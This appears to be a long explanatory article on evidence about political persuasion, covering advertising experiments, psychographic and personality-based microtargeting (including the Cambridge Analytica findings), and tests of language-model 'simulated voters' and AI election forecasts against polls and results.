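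The visits also affected who answered the survey. Among people with no record of voting, those assigned a visit were 3.9 points less likely to respond, so the survey alone would have been misleading. Among respondents, the visits appear to have raised turnout by 1.5 points, but official records for all 56,000 people show no significant effect.

An uplift model for turnout can avoid this problem by using the voter file, which covers people who refuse surveys, but a model for persuasion has no such record. If visits annoy some people enough that they stop answering the phone, the model learns mostly from the people who didn't mind. The organisation could then send canvassers back to the kind of voter they had annoyed.

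### Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. This had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarisation, overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately.

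Allcott and colleagues also found that most presidential advertisements went to the parties' own supporters, and that requests for money were the most common kind. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well advertising would work on carefully chosen undecided voters, but it shows that the targeting that campaigns actually used had little measurable effect on votes.

Advertising that has little effect can still be worth buying if it is cheap enough. According to a Cato Institute research brief on the study, $1,000 of additional spending produced at most 8.7 votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, and at most 30 net votes once switching is included. Earlier estimates for television were about 6 votes per $1,000. These limits leave open whether online advertising was a better buy than television or worthless. Acronym's result among Biden leaners comes to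 about 0.9 extra voters per $1,000, well within the first limit.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned digital advertisements to precincts and compared election results rather than surveying voters. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times, and their estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was small and fairly precise.

### Better recipients or a better advertisement

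Small average effects would matter less if advertising worked very well on some people, since a campaign could target them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested that possibility in 59 experiments with 34,000 people, using 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. The effects were small regardless of the advertisement's sponsor, its message or the party the viewer preferred.

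In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that campaigns had run in 2018 and 2020 on the testing platform Swayable, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. They had the complete archive, so failed tests were included. The advertisements differed only slightly in how well they persuaded people, but by enough to matter to a campaign. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were poor guides to which ones would do well, so a campaign has to test its advertisements.

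Both findings can be true because a difference can be small in absolute terms and large relative to a small average. Suppose advertisements raise support by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of half a point between them. A researcher looking for circumstances in which advertising changes opinion dramatically will find none. But a campaign that picks the best of five advertisements can expect an effect of about 1.6 points, nearly 60 percent more than average, for the same airtime.

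Now suppose that voters differ by just as much in how they respond, which is generous to targeting in light of what Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found. In an electorate of a million, a campaign with perfect knowledge of these differences could persuade the following numbers of people:

| Strategy | Budget reaches 10% | Budget reaches 50% | Budget reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advertisement, random recipients | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
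| Average advertisement, most responsive recipients | 1,900 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Best of five advertisements, random recipients | 1,600 | 7,900 | 15,800 |

A campaign can choose both its recipients and its advertisement. Choosing recipients helps more if the campaign can reach only a few people, as in the text-message experiment, while choosing the advertisement helps more if it can reach half the electorate. If it can reach everybody, choosing recipients helps only if the advertisement puts some people off.

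Learning which advertisement is best is also easier than learning which voters respond. The tests in the archive averaged about four advertisements and 3,400 respondents. If the control group was the same size as each advertisement's group, about 650 people saw each advertisement. The support measured among them would have a standard error of about 2 points, four times the assumed spread between advertisements. Picking the apparent winner would gain only about 0.13 points over the average advertisement, compared with 0.51 for a campaign that knew the true effects.

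But if the campaign used the same 3,400 people to rank ten groups of voters by how they respond to one advertisement, it would have only 170 viewers and 170 non-viewers in each group. Choosing the best five groups would gain about 0.03 points. (Analysts can reduce the error in both cases by adjusting for respondents' party and earlier opinions.)

These gains depend on the best advertisement in a survey also winning votes. In a survey experiment, people watch the advertisement because the researcher asks them to, and they answer questions immediately afterwards. If every advertisement's effect then fades by the same proportion, the best one remains the best, but its lead shrinks by that proportion. If the effects have almost disappeared by election day, as the field experiments on early contact suggest, choosing the best advertisement gains few votes.

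Testing an advertisement costs the same whatever the size of the audience, but the benefit grows with the number of people reached. If the better advertisement persuades an extra half a percentage point of its audience, a campaign gains 500 people when it reaches 100,000 and 50,000 when it reaches 10 million. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing therefore increases the advantage of better-funded campaigns.

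Testing has still become routine. Swayable, which sells these tests, reports in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran them for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025, and that the best tenth of advertisements were persuasive whatever issue they covered. But the top tenth of any large set of noisy results would look persuasive even if every advertisement worked equally well. Retesting the top advertisements on new respondents would show how much of their lead was luck.

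## Experiments on matching messages to personality and other traits

A campaign that has tested several advertisements can send each person the one that seems to suit them best. *Psychographic targeting* bases this choice on personality or values, which campaigns often infer from what people do online.

### From a Facebook Like to a vote

Psychographic targeting wins a vote only if the campaign infers a person's personality correctly, has a message that suits that personality better than its other messages do, and changes how the person votes.

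To infer personality from online activity, researchers start with people who have shared their activity and taken a personality test. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, used the myPersonality database, which holds millions of users' Facebook Likes and their scores on a 100-question test. For each thing users had liked, such as a band or a television show, the researchers averaged the scores of its fans. "Stargate" and "Computers" had some of the most introverted fans, and "Making People Laugh" had some of the most extraverted. An algorithm can combine all of a person's Likes to estimate their personality even if they never took the test.

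These patterns can go out of date. Matz and colleagues suggest that liking *Game of Thrones* may have been a good sign of introversion when the series began in 2011 but a worse one after it became widely popular.

Matz and Kosinski (2019) write that even basic digital records allow accurate estimates of many personal attributes, including political ideology. But an estimate can be useful for research and still be wrong about a great many individuals. Let *r* be the correlation between the estimated trait and the test score, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. If both follow bell curves, then

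share of people placed on the correct side of the average = ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

A correlation of 0.4 puts 63 percent of people on the correct side, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

In a hypothetical campaign, half the voters are introverts and half are extraverts, and there is one message for each group. Each message raises support by 4 points among the voters it suits and by 2 points among the others, so sending either one to everyone gains 3 points. Sending every voter the right message gains 4. The table shows how much of that extra point remains when some voters get the wrong message.

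| Assumption added at each step | Gain over one message for everyone | Extra supporters per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect matching | 1.00 points | 10,000 |
| The campaign infers personality correctly for 63% of people | 0.26 points | 2,600 |
| Half of its pairs of messages work equally well on both types | 0.13 points | 1,300 |
| A quarter of the effect lasts until people vote | 0.03 points | 330 |

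The losses multiply, so a moderate error at each step leaves very little at the end. The assumption behind the last step may be too optimistic, since most of the early persuasion that Kalla and Broockman reviewed had disappeared when researchers measured it again.

A campaign can improve its accuracy by tailoring messages only for people with extreme estimates. With the same correlation of 0.4, it would correctly classify a little over three quarters of the people in the top and bottom tenths. That doubles the gain per person targeted, but the other four fifths of the electorate get the standard message, so the total gain is less than half as large.

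### Three advertising studies on Facebook

Matz and colleagues tested personality matching with consumer product advertisements that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected people who had liked a page whose fans were especially introverted or extraverted, or especially high or low in openness to experience (a preference for novelty over convention).

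In the largest study, a British beauty retailer advertised to more than 3.1 million women for a week. Introverted and extraverted audiences each saw some advertisements written for introverts and some written for extraverts. Women who saw a matching advertisement were 54 percent more likely to buy something, though no more likely to click. The second study tested advertisements for a crossword app on people with high or low openness. Matching advertisements got 38 percent more clicks and 31 percent more installations than mismatched ones.

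However, the retailer made only 390 sales, about one for every 8,000 women reached. Matching advertisements produced 15 purchases per 100,000 women and mismatched ones produced 10, so the 54 percent increase amounts to one extra purchase for every 19,000 women.

The published totals allow a fairer comparison with the single advertisement that sold best overall. The figures are purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached.

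| Audience | Matching advertisement | Mismatched advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty products, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

The retailer's advertisements designed for introverts sold more overall. With audiences of equal size, showing them to everyone would have produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000, compared with 15.1 when advertisements were matched to personality. Knowing people's personalities would therefore have added about 11 percent, or 1.5 purchases per 100,000. That gain comes entirely from the extraverts, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in their purchases nearly one time in ten.

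For the crossword app, matching gained nothing. People with high openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the advertisement written for people with low openness, so the best policy was to show that one to everybody. (The difference among people with high openness was small enough to be chance.)

A third study promoted a puzzle-shooting game to fans of similar games, who were on average introverted. The company's usual advertisement promised intense action. The tailored one asked, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The tailored advertisement produced 37 installations per 10,000 people and the usual one 32. The study didn't test the two advertisements on an extraverted audience, so the tailored one may have been more effective regardless of personality, although Matz and colleagues offer evidence that this doesn't explain the whole difference.

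Matching can still be a good investment for a retailer. The matching beauty advertisements cost about £8 per sale, compared with £10 to £16 for the mismatched ones, and the profit was several times the advertising cost. But an election has a fixed number of voters, and a gain of 1.5 per 100,000 in an electorate of 5 million is 75 people.

Matz and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they inferred each person's personality from a single Like, whereas a campaign could use the full history. A full history would make the inference more accurate, but they also chose the Likes with the most extreme fans, and most voters have less extreme personalities. Kosinski told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the research confirmed psychological targeting to be "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion", but the studies measured sales of cosmetics and downloads of games, and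 people usually have firmer views about political parties than about such products.

### Who saw which advertisement

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that the three studies were not properly randomised, because Facebook's algorithm selected which people in each audience saw each advertisement, favouring those likely to respond.

Suppose that an audience contains keen shoppers, who make 20 purchases per 100,000 people whichever advertisement they see, and others, who make 5. If the algorithm finds more keen shoppers for the matching advertisement, so that they make up two thirds of its viewers and one third of the other's, then

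matching advertisement: ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 5 = 15 purchases per 100,000

mismatched advertisement: ⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 5 = 10 purchases per 100,000

These are the rates in the beauty study, and in this example neither advertisement persuades anyone better than the other.

The advertisements in the crossword study may have been delivered unevenly. Among people with low openness, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 and the mismatched one 8,926, although differences in price or budget could also explain the gap. The groups in the beauty study were nearly equal in size, but they could still have contained different kinds of people.

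Other research shows that a lack of randomisation can cause large errors. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) used 15 randomised experiments at Facebook to check whether statistical adjustments to non-random data would give the same answers. The adjusted estimates were too high, and in half of the experiments they were off by a factor of three. Comparing two advertisements for the same product should produce less bias than comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who saw none, but a much smaller bias would be enough to produce a 54 percent difference.

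*Reply to Eckles et al*, by the original researchers, accepts that these algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but considers them unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The beauty study gives this view some support, because each advertisement sold better to its intended audience. If an algorithm had only found better customers for one advertisement, that advertisement would have sold better in both audiences. But an algorithm that learns separately for each combination of advertisement and audience could produce the pattern, so the study does not rule out the objection.

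Facebook's own tool for comparing advertisements, known as an A/B test, doesn't solve the problem. It randomly divides users between two advertisements, but Facebook's algorithm still chooses which users in each group see theirs. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) warns that such tests don't support the same causal conclusions as a randomised experiment. It still recommends them to advertisers who only want to know which advertisement will do best on the same platform with the same settings. A campaign with that aim doesn't need to know why an advertisement won, but researchers testing whether personality made the difference have to control which users see each advertisement.

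### What Cambridge Analytica had

Cambridge Analytica was the brand name of a group of British and American companies that worked for Republican campaigns. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), Matz and colleagues were the first to test the approach the group turned out to be using, which was to find people with particular personalities through proxies such as Likes. In its marketing material, the group claimed to have "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans".

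Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and concluded that this may have been an exaggeration. It found evidence of these holdings in September 2015, among others:

| Data | Items per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | About 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | About 500 | 160 million |
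| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook Likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Personality and similar inventories | 10 | 30 million |

Someone who appeared in all of these would have had about 4,100 data points. The list is incomplete, so some people may have had more, but most of the 160 million registered voters had no Facebook or personality data.

The personality data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. His Facebook app gave people a personality quiz and collected their Likes, along with data about their friends. About 300,000 people used the app, and Facebook estimated that it gathered data on up to 87 million. Kogan's company then matched about 30 million of them to American voter records by name, date of birth and location. At most about 1 percent of those 30 million could have taken the quiz, so the personality scores for the rest were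 predictions.

Cambridge Analytica combined these predictions with estimates of how often people voted and which party they supported, then used machine learning to extend scores for partisanship and other traits to everyone in its database. The inputs included Facebook likes for the Bible, the National Rifle Association and Obama's re-election. Much of the product was therefore an ordinary support score with some Facebook data added. The company used the scores to find clusters of similar people that campaigns could advertise to.

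The ICO found no proprietary technology in this work. The company mostly used free, widely available software and tried several standard models to see which predicted best. The models had some success with the people in their training data, but the ICO thought their accuracy on anyone else "was likely much lower". Internal messages showed that some staff also doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

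The regulator could not determine whether any particular campaign used Kogan's data, although it suspected that the data was used in the 2016 presidential election. It ruled out the data's use in the Brexit referendum, because the data was about American voters. It also found that the company had done only a little work for the campaign group Leave.EU, on the membership list of the UK Independence Party. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm, handled online advertising for the official Leave campaign. It uploaded the campaign's data to Facebook and used the site's standard tool for finding similar users.

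The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was investigating breaches of data protection law, so it did not test whether the advertising changed any votes. Its technical account is also incomplete, because some of the devices were damaged or encrypted and several senior figures refused interviews.

### The best message for each type of person

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of what microtargeting itself adds. They compared tailored messages with the best single message, and showed people the messages directly so that no algorithm could choose the audience.

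In the experiment described in MIT News' *Study*, more than 23,000 people took part in a first round about two policies, an immigration bill called the U.S. Citizenship Act and a universal basic income. Some read only basic information about the policy, while each of the others also saw one of many persuasive messages. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the answers to predict how well each message would work on people with given traits, such as party, ideology, age or moral values.

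For example, if party is the only trait, the model estimates each message's effect separately among Democrats and Republicans, and a new Democrat gets the message with the largest effect among Democrats.

A second round, with more than 5,000 people, compared the strategies. Some participants saw the message the model selected for them, some saw the message that had done best overall, some saw a random message, and a control group saw none. Testing the model's selections on different people guarded against chance results in the first round.

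Targeting by one trait was about 70 percent more persuasive than sending everyone the best single message. Matching did much better here than in the Facebook studies, and against a tougher baseline. The gain varied by policy. For immigration, targeted messages were more than twice as persuasive as the best single one, according to *Political micro-targeting*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

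Matching messages to two, three or four traits worked no better than matching them to one. This may be because a single trait such as party already captures most of the differences in how people respond to a political message. Kim and Zilinsky similarly found that once a model of voting included a person's party, little else improved its predictions.

The other likely reason is a shortage of data. With 11,500 people per policy and, say, 20 messages plus a control group, about 550 people see each message. Splitting them by party leaves about 275 in each of two groups. Splitting them by four traits with two values each leaves about 34 in each of 16 groups, and support measured in a group that small has a standard error of nearly 9 points. A good model does better than this by using data from other groups to estimate each one, but it still has to detect differences of a few points or less. The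 extra traits might have been useful with a much larger first round.

The participants had also told the researchers their traits, which most voters never do for a campaign. Suppose the best single message raises support by 2 points on average and perfect matching raises it by 3.4, which is a gain of 70 percent. With two equal groups and two messages, each working as well on its own group as the other does, a message has an effect of 3.4 points on the right group and 0.6 on the wrong one. At the 67 percent accuracy that Igielnik and colleagues found for party in commercial voter files,

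average effect = 0.67 × 3.4 + 0.33 × 0.6 ≈ 2.5 points

and the gain over the best single message falls from 70 percent to 24. States that register voters by party give campaigns better information, so the loss there should be smaller.

Tappin and colleagues also tested a campaign that can choose which issue to raise with each person. They used professionally made videos on several issues, all intended to move people to the left. Targeting clearly beat a strategy without testing or targeting, but it did no better than showing everyone a single tested advertisement.

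One message may have been best for nearly everyone, leaving little for matching to add. If one video is much better made than the others, or raises an issue on which most people are open to persuasion, a model should pick it for almost everyone, and its occasional exceptions are as likely to be mistakes as improvements. In the immigration test, all the messages argued for the same bill, and the model had to pick the argument that suited each group. Different arguments for one policy may divide people by party more sharply than videos on different issues do.

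David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the results show an advantage for targeting but that it is "clearly not mind control". He also said that a company can keep improving its targeting by watching who buys its products, while a campaign can't see how individuals vote because ballots are secret. The experiments measured support for policies immediately after people saw a message, so they don't show whether targeting would increase votes for a candidate by as much.

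### Trials with political advertisements

Jacobs-Harukawa ran an online survey using five real advertisements against Joe Biden from the 2020 presidential election. Each participant saw one. One group saw an advertisement picked at random, and Jacobs-Harukawa used their answers to train a model to predict which advertisement would most damage Biden's standing with each type of person. Another group saw the advertisements the model chose for them.

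Using a model to choose advertisements had no significant average effect on people who identified with a party. Among people without a party who had not yet voted, it increased dislike of Biden by 8.7 points. Campaigns most want to reach these voters, so the result would matter a great deal if it held up. However, it applies to one subgroup, and the model's choices were compared with randomly chosen advertisements. The model may have found one advertisement that worked well on everyone without a party, in which case a campaign could get the same benefit by testing its advertisements and ignoring everything about viewers except their lack of a party.

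Trials of personality matching in politics have generally found a modest advantage. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, published in 2025, drew on 1,552 political messages that had run on Facebook in Britain. A language model estimated how much each would appeal to people with high openness. Participants found advertisements that matched their openness more persuasive, and a pop-up warning that someone might be targeting them did not remove the advantage.

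These advertisements already existed and were not written as pairs that differed only in tone, so they may also have differed in what they argued. If openness is correlated with particular political views, some of the matching messages were simply ones the participants already agreed with. A campaign could find those people more easily from their party registration.

Rated persuasiveness is also only an indirect measure of a message's effect on votes. Even on these ratings, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports "rather small" effects of matching, in trials that used mostly AI-written messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports no advantage for AI-tailored messages over the best untargeted one.

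Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* reanalyses the data from one personality-matching study. Some advertisements were much more persuasive than others, and some people were much easier to persuade. Both differences were far larger than the gain from matching advertisements to personalities. Stafford thinks campaigns miss much of the benefit of choosing better advertisements because their young, highly political staff assume that what works on them will also work on swing voters.

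## AI predictions tested against surveys and elections

Researchers can use language models to simulate individual voters without interviewing anyone. A researcher describes a person, asks the model how that person would vote, and repeats this for thousands of descriptions. These *simulated voters* cost much less than a survey, and several companies now sell them. A language model can also forecast the election result directly from polls and news, without simulating individuals.

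### From a description to a vote share

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe a procedure they built for the survey company Verasight. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from anonymised census records, which give each person's age, sex, race, education, income and location. The census doesn't record politics, so they applied multilevel regression, as in MRP, to about 15,000 real survey interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and main source of news.

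They then wrote up each profile as an interview and gave it to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. One profile describes a Black man in South Carolina, aged 45 to 64, with no education beyond high school and a household income below $25,000. He is a very liberal independent who didn't vote in 2024. They instructed the model to reason from party and ideology first, then from past vote, demographics and interest in politics, and to give a probability for each possible answer.

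The last step is to weight the simulated voters so they match the population, then average their probabilities. As with MRP, an election forecast also has to allow for turnout.

Whether a model gives probabilities or single answers affects its estimate of overall opinion. Suppose 100 people share a profile and 65 of them approve of the president. A model that always gives the most likely answer will predict 100 approvals, while one that gives probabilities can predict 65.

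### Early results and the problem of memory

Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave a language model descriptions of thousands of people from a long-running American election survey. Its predictions matched their votes 90 percent of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* High accuracy is to be expected when a description includes the person's party, because Kim and Zilinsky found that party identification predicts most votes even without AI.

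Later work was less encouraging. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that such techniques worked much better for majority groups, especially white people. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers varied far less than real ones. They also found that the same prompt gave different results at different times over three months, so a pollster who relied on such a model could mistake a software update for a change in public opinion.

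These tests also used surveys and elections that may have been covered in the models' training text, which includes election results, exit polls and articles about both. A model trained on the exit polls can give each group roughly the right vote share, and the weighted total will then be about right even if the model has no predictive ability.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election from profiles of people on a survey panel. The GPT-4o models' average errors were in the same range as those of late estimates by major Czech pollsters. But the pollsters published their estimates before the vote, while OpenAI trained the models after it, so the training data may have included the result. The study also used separate prompts to test what information about the election the models could reproduce. A bad answer to such a prompt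 wouldn't rule out influence from the training data, because a model may fail to state the result and still associate each type of voter with the right party.

### Forecasts of 14 Senate races

The clean solution is to forecast an election before it happens. Verasight did this for 14 competitive Senate races in 2026, using a version of the procedure above. The researchers built a table of 21 million voter types, like those used for MRP, and adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and 2026 survey figures on party identification. They drew 1,000 simulated voters per state, got vote probabilities from OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol, and froze the forecasts five weeks before election day. They then compared both the forecasts and polling averages from the same date with the vote count as of November 5.

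| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Each method's error combines a lean shared by all the races with scatter around that lean. Removing the lean leaves an error of √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the simulated voters and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.1, for the polls. So about half of the gap between the two methods comes from the simulated voters' larger Republican lean, and half from their less accurate predictions of how the races differ.

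The simulated voters got the direction of most differences between groups right, but made the differences too small. They did worst on young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Errors on 2024 nonvoters could account for much of the extra Republican lean. In the Voter Poll, this group backed Democrats for the House by 46 points. If they made up a tenth of the electorate and a model gave Democrats a lead of only 20 points among them, the overall margin would be 2.6 points too Republican.

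Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Morris also runs FiftyPlusOne, whose forecasts depend on polls, so both have an interest in the outcome. Verasight also supplied data for the Voter Poll, which was the benchmark for the group differences. But the main comparison is hard to distort, because both forecasts have the same date and are scored against the official count. The more serious limitation is that the study tests one team's method in one election. Another design might do better, and a difference of one winner in 14 could easily be luck.

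### An error in the other direction

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) used more elaborate simulated voters in *Polling Without People*. They gave each voter an invented biography and memories of important events, and exposed some of them to news. The model then answered survey questions in stages based on research into how people respond to them. They used MRP to turn one week's answers into national and district estimates for the House.

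The simulated voters produced an estimated Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Adding detail beyond demographics had moved the estimate towards the Democrats. Jonaitis and colleagues describe leftward bias as a persistent problem, which was reasonable given the polls. But the vote count pointed to a lead of about 14 points, so the simulation overstated the Democratic lead by a little under 5 points and the polls understated it by a little over 5.

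That doesn't make the two methods equally good. A method with a built-in Democratic lean will look better whenever polls underestimate Democrats, but would have looked terrible in 2016, 2020 or 2024. Verasight's simulated voters leaned the other way in the same election, so forecasters can't correct for this by subtracting the same bias from every model.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

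A *digital twin* is a simulation of one real person, based on that person's own answers. Marketers also use the term loosely for any detailed simulated respondent. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas 2026), the researcher Claudio Novelli places true digital twins at one end of a spectrum and invented characters at the other. Invented characters tend to show the "average persona effect", meaning that language models imitate typical behaviour well and unusual people badly.

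The public dataset Twin-2K-500 has answers from more than 2,000 people to more than 500 questions each. Its creators withheld some of the answers and had digital twins predict them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that the twins were right 72 percent of the time on average. They were 88 percent as accurate as people repeating their own earlier answers, which implies that people matched those answers about 82 percent of the time.

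Campaigns and pollsters need answers to new questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* argues that the encouraging evidence comes from a small set of known experiments and surveys, which may overlap with the models' training data. Collecting five hundred answers from each person is also expensive, and a pollster could instead ask the same people how they plan to vote.

Morris and colleagues tested their simulated respondents, who were not copies of survey participants, on 16 political questions. These are some of the average errors across the possible answers:

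| Question | Average error |
|---|---|
| Which party to support for Congress | 1.8 points |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 points |
| New tariffs | 5.3 points |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 11.0 points |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 points |

The first two errors are close to what a new poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance. Both are on questions for which pollsters have published thousands of results that a language model can learn from, so a simulated answer adds little to what anyone can look up. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a model misidentified the more popular side of an unfamiliar question about local zoning rules. In another, the average error across 52 mostly non-political questions was 14.5 points.

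The errors were also larger within each party than overall. Across the 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points for the whole population, but 13.8 among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, because the model predicted that each party was more evenly split than it was. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel in the total, so a forecaster can tolerate them, but they are too large for a campaign that wants to know what Democrats think.

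Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Meng's point about large, biased samples applies here, since every added respondent comes from the same model and repeats its mistakes. Combining two companies' models didn't help, and adding current news to each profile usually made the answers worse, because the model treated the news as an instruction and gave the respondents similar views. The largest improvement came from making the model reason through each profile before answering, which cut the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

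Pew Research Center also reported that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). But the errors followed a different pattern, in which simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

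Part of the conflict may come from the form of the answers. Models that choose one answer per person tend to turn a majority into near-unanimity, while models that give probabilities can spread them too evenly. The Verasight experiments offer slight evidence of this. When asked for a predicted response to the zoning question, the model exaggerated both sides and almost never answered "don't know". The later version, which gave probabilities, made the parties look more alike. A researcher who saw only one of these designs could easily correct the next one in the wrong direction.

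### Results from companies that sell simulated voters

The best-known company selling AI predictions in politics is Aaru, an American start-up. Its early work used census data to reproduce voting districts, and Semafor's *No people, no problem* reports that it predicted a primary to within 371 votes. In November 2024 it forecast that Kamala Harris would win the presidency (Semafor, *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*, 2024), but she lost. Roytburg (2026) reports that Aaru more recently simulated the voters in New York's mayoral primary, using data such as card purchases and food-delivery orders, and came within 2,000 votes of the final count.

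The two close calls must include some luck, however good the model is. Even a perfectly random sample of 10,000 voters is typically off by half a percentage point, which is 5,000 votes in an election with a million voters. The wrong call in 2024 isn't very damning either, because the election was close and many forecasters treated it as a coin toss. A fair test needs a complete list of the company's forecasts, made public before each vote, so that nobody can pick out the successes afterwards. No seller seems to have published a scored set of forecasts for the 2026 midterms. (Nickerson and Rogers's finding that consumer data adds little to past political behaviour is also a reason to doubt that food-delivery orders explain Aaru's successes.)

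Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated survey respondents, supported a study led by the London School of Economics. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports that the researchers surveyed 7,755 people through seven sampling services, including online panels and recruitment on Facebook and Instagram. The simulated results could fall within the range of the seven human samples. The more those samples disagreed, the less this shows about accuracy. If they put support for a policy between 40 and 55 percent, a simulated figure of 41 percent would fall within the range even if true support were 52 percent.

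Novelli advises parties to weigh the risk before using a simulated focus group. One may be good enough for brainstorming messages internally, but not for deciding whether to enter an alliance. He advises against ever using one to learn how people make sense of politics.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models have been better at estimating the probability of an event than at standing in for voters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks them to forecast real events whose outcomes are not yet known, and compares them with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an early edition, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). The models had already overtaken the median member of the public.

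In a later edition, the gap was 0.017 points. The best model, a preview of Grok 4.20 run in October 2025, scored 0.102. A forecaster who always gave the correct outcome a 68 percent chance would score about 0.102, and one who always gave it 71 percent would score about 0.085. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Much stronger models have appeared since, so they may have caught up already.

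A specialised system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench earlier. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes this system, which searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event, and then adjusts the final probability for known biases. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market price, but the average of its forecast and the price was more accurate than the price alone.

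A model that copies a market's price gets the same Brier score as the market, so a good score doesn't necessarily show that the model has added any information. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published analysis by Vaticinus Research, tried to measure what models add to the price in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Leading models added almost nothing, and newer ones did no better. Superforecasters added far more, although only one round of human forecasts was available. The result for models seems to conflict with *AIA Forecaster*, which found a gain from combining a model with the market. The difference could come from that system's search and adjustments, or from the choice of questions.

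These benchmarks cover many kinds of event, so they are only indirect evidence about elections. *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026) describes a more direct but informal test. Two weeks before the vote, Wheeler had ten chatbots read the polls, the betting markets and Wheeler's own model. All ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without the polls, six of the ten predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

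Ten correct answers are much less evidence than ten independent forecasts would be, because the chatbots had all read the same sources. Wheeler calls the result "one opinion in ten costumes". On election day, Morris recorded chances of about 76 percent for a Democratic Senate on both Polymarket and Kalshi, so a chatbot that simply named the market favourite would also have been right. Testing whether language models forecast elections better than polling averages do would require scoring their probabilities or margins for many individual races.

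### Limits of skill and limits of information

A forecast can fail because the model uses its information badly, or because the information isn't there. Suppose a party really has an 80 percent chance of winning, given everything anyone could know before the vote. A perfect forecaster says 80 percent and has an expected Brier score of

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

A more intelligent model can't improve on that without new facts. Wheeler's chatbots illustrate this crudely, since the same models produced different answers with and without the polls.

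In the Senate test, the polls were 3.8 points too Republican and the simulated voters were 5.7 points too Republican. Roughly 1.9 points of the simulation's error were a failure of the simulation itself, because better information was public on the same day. The other 3.8 points would have been hard to avoid for any model using only published polls and past results.

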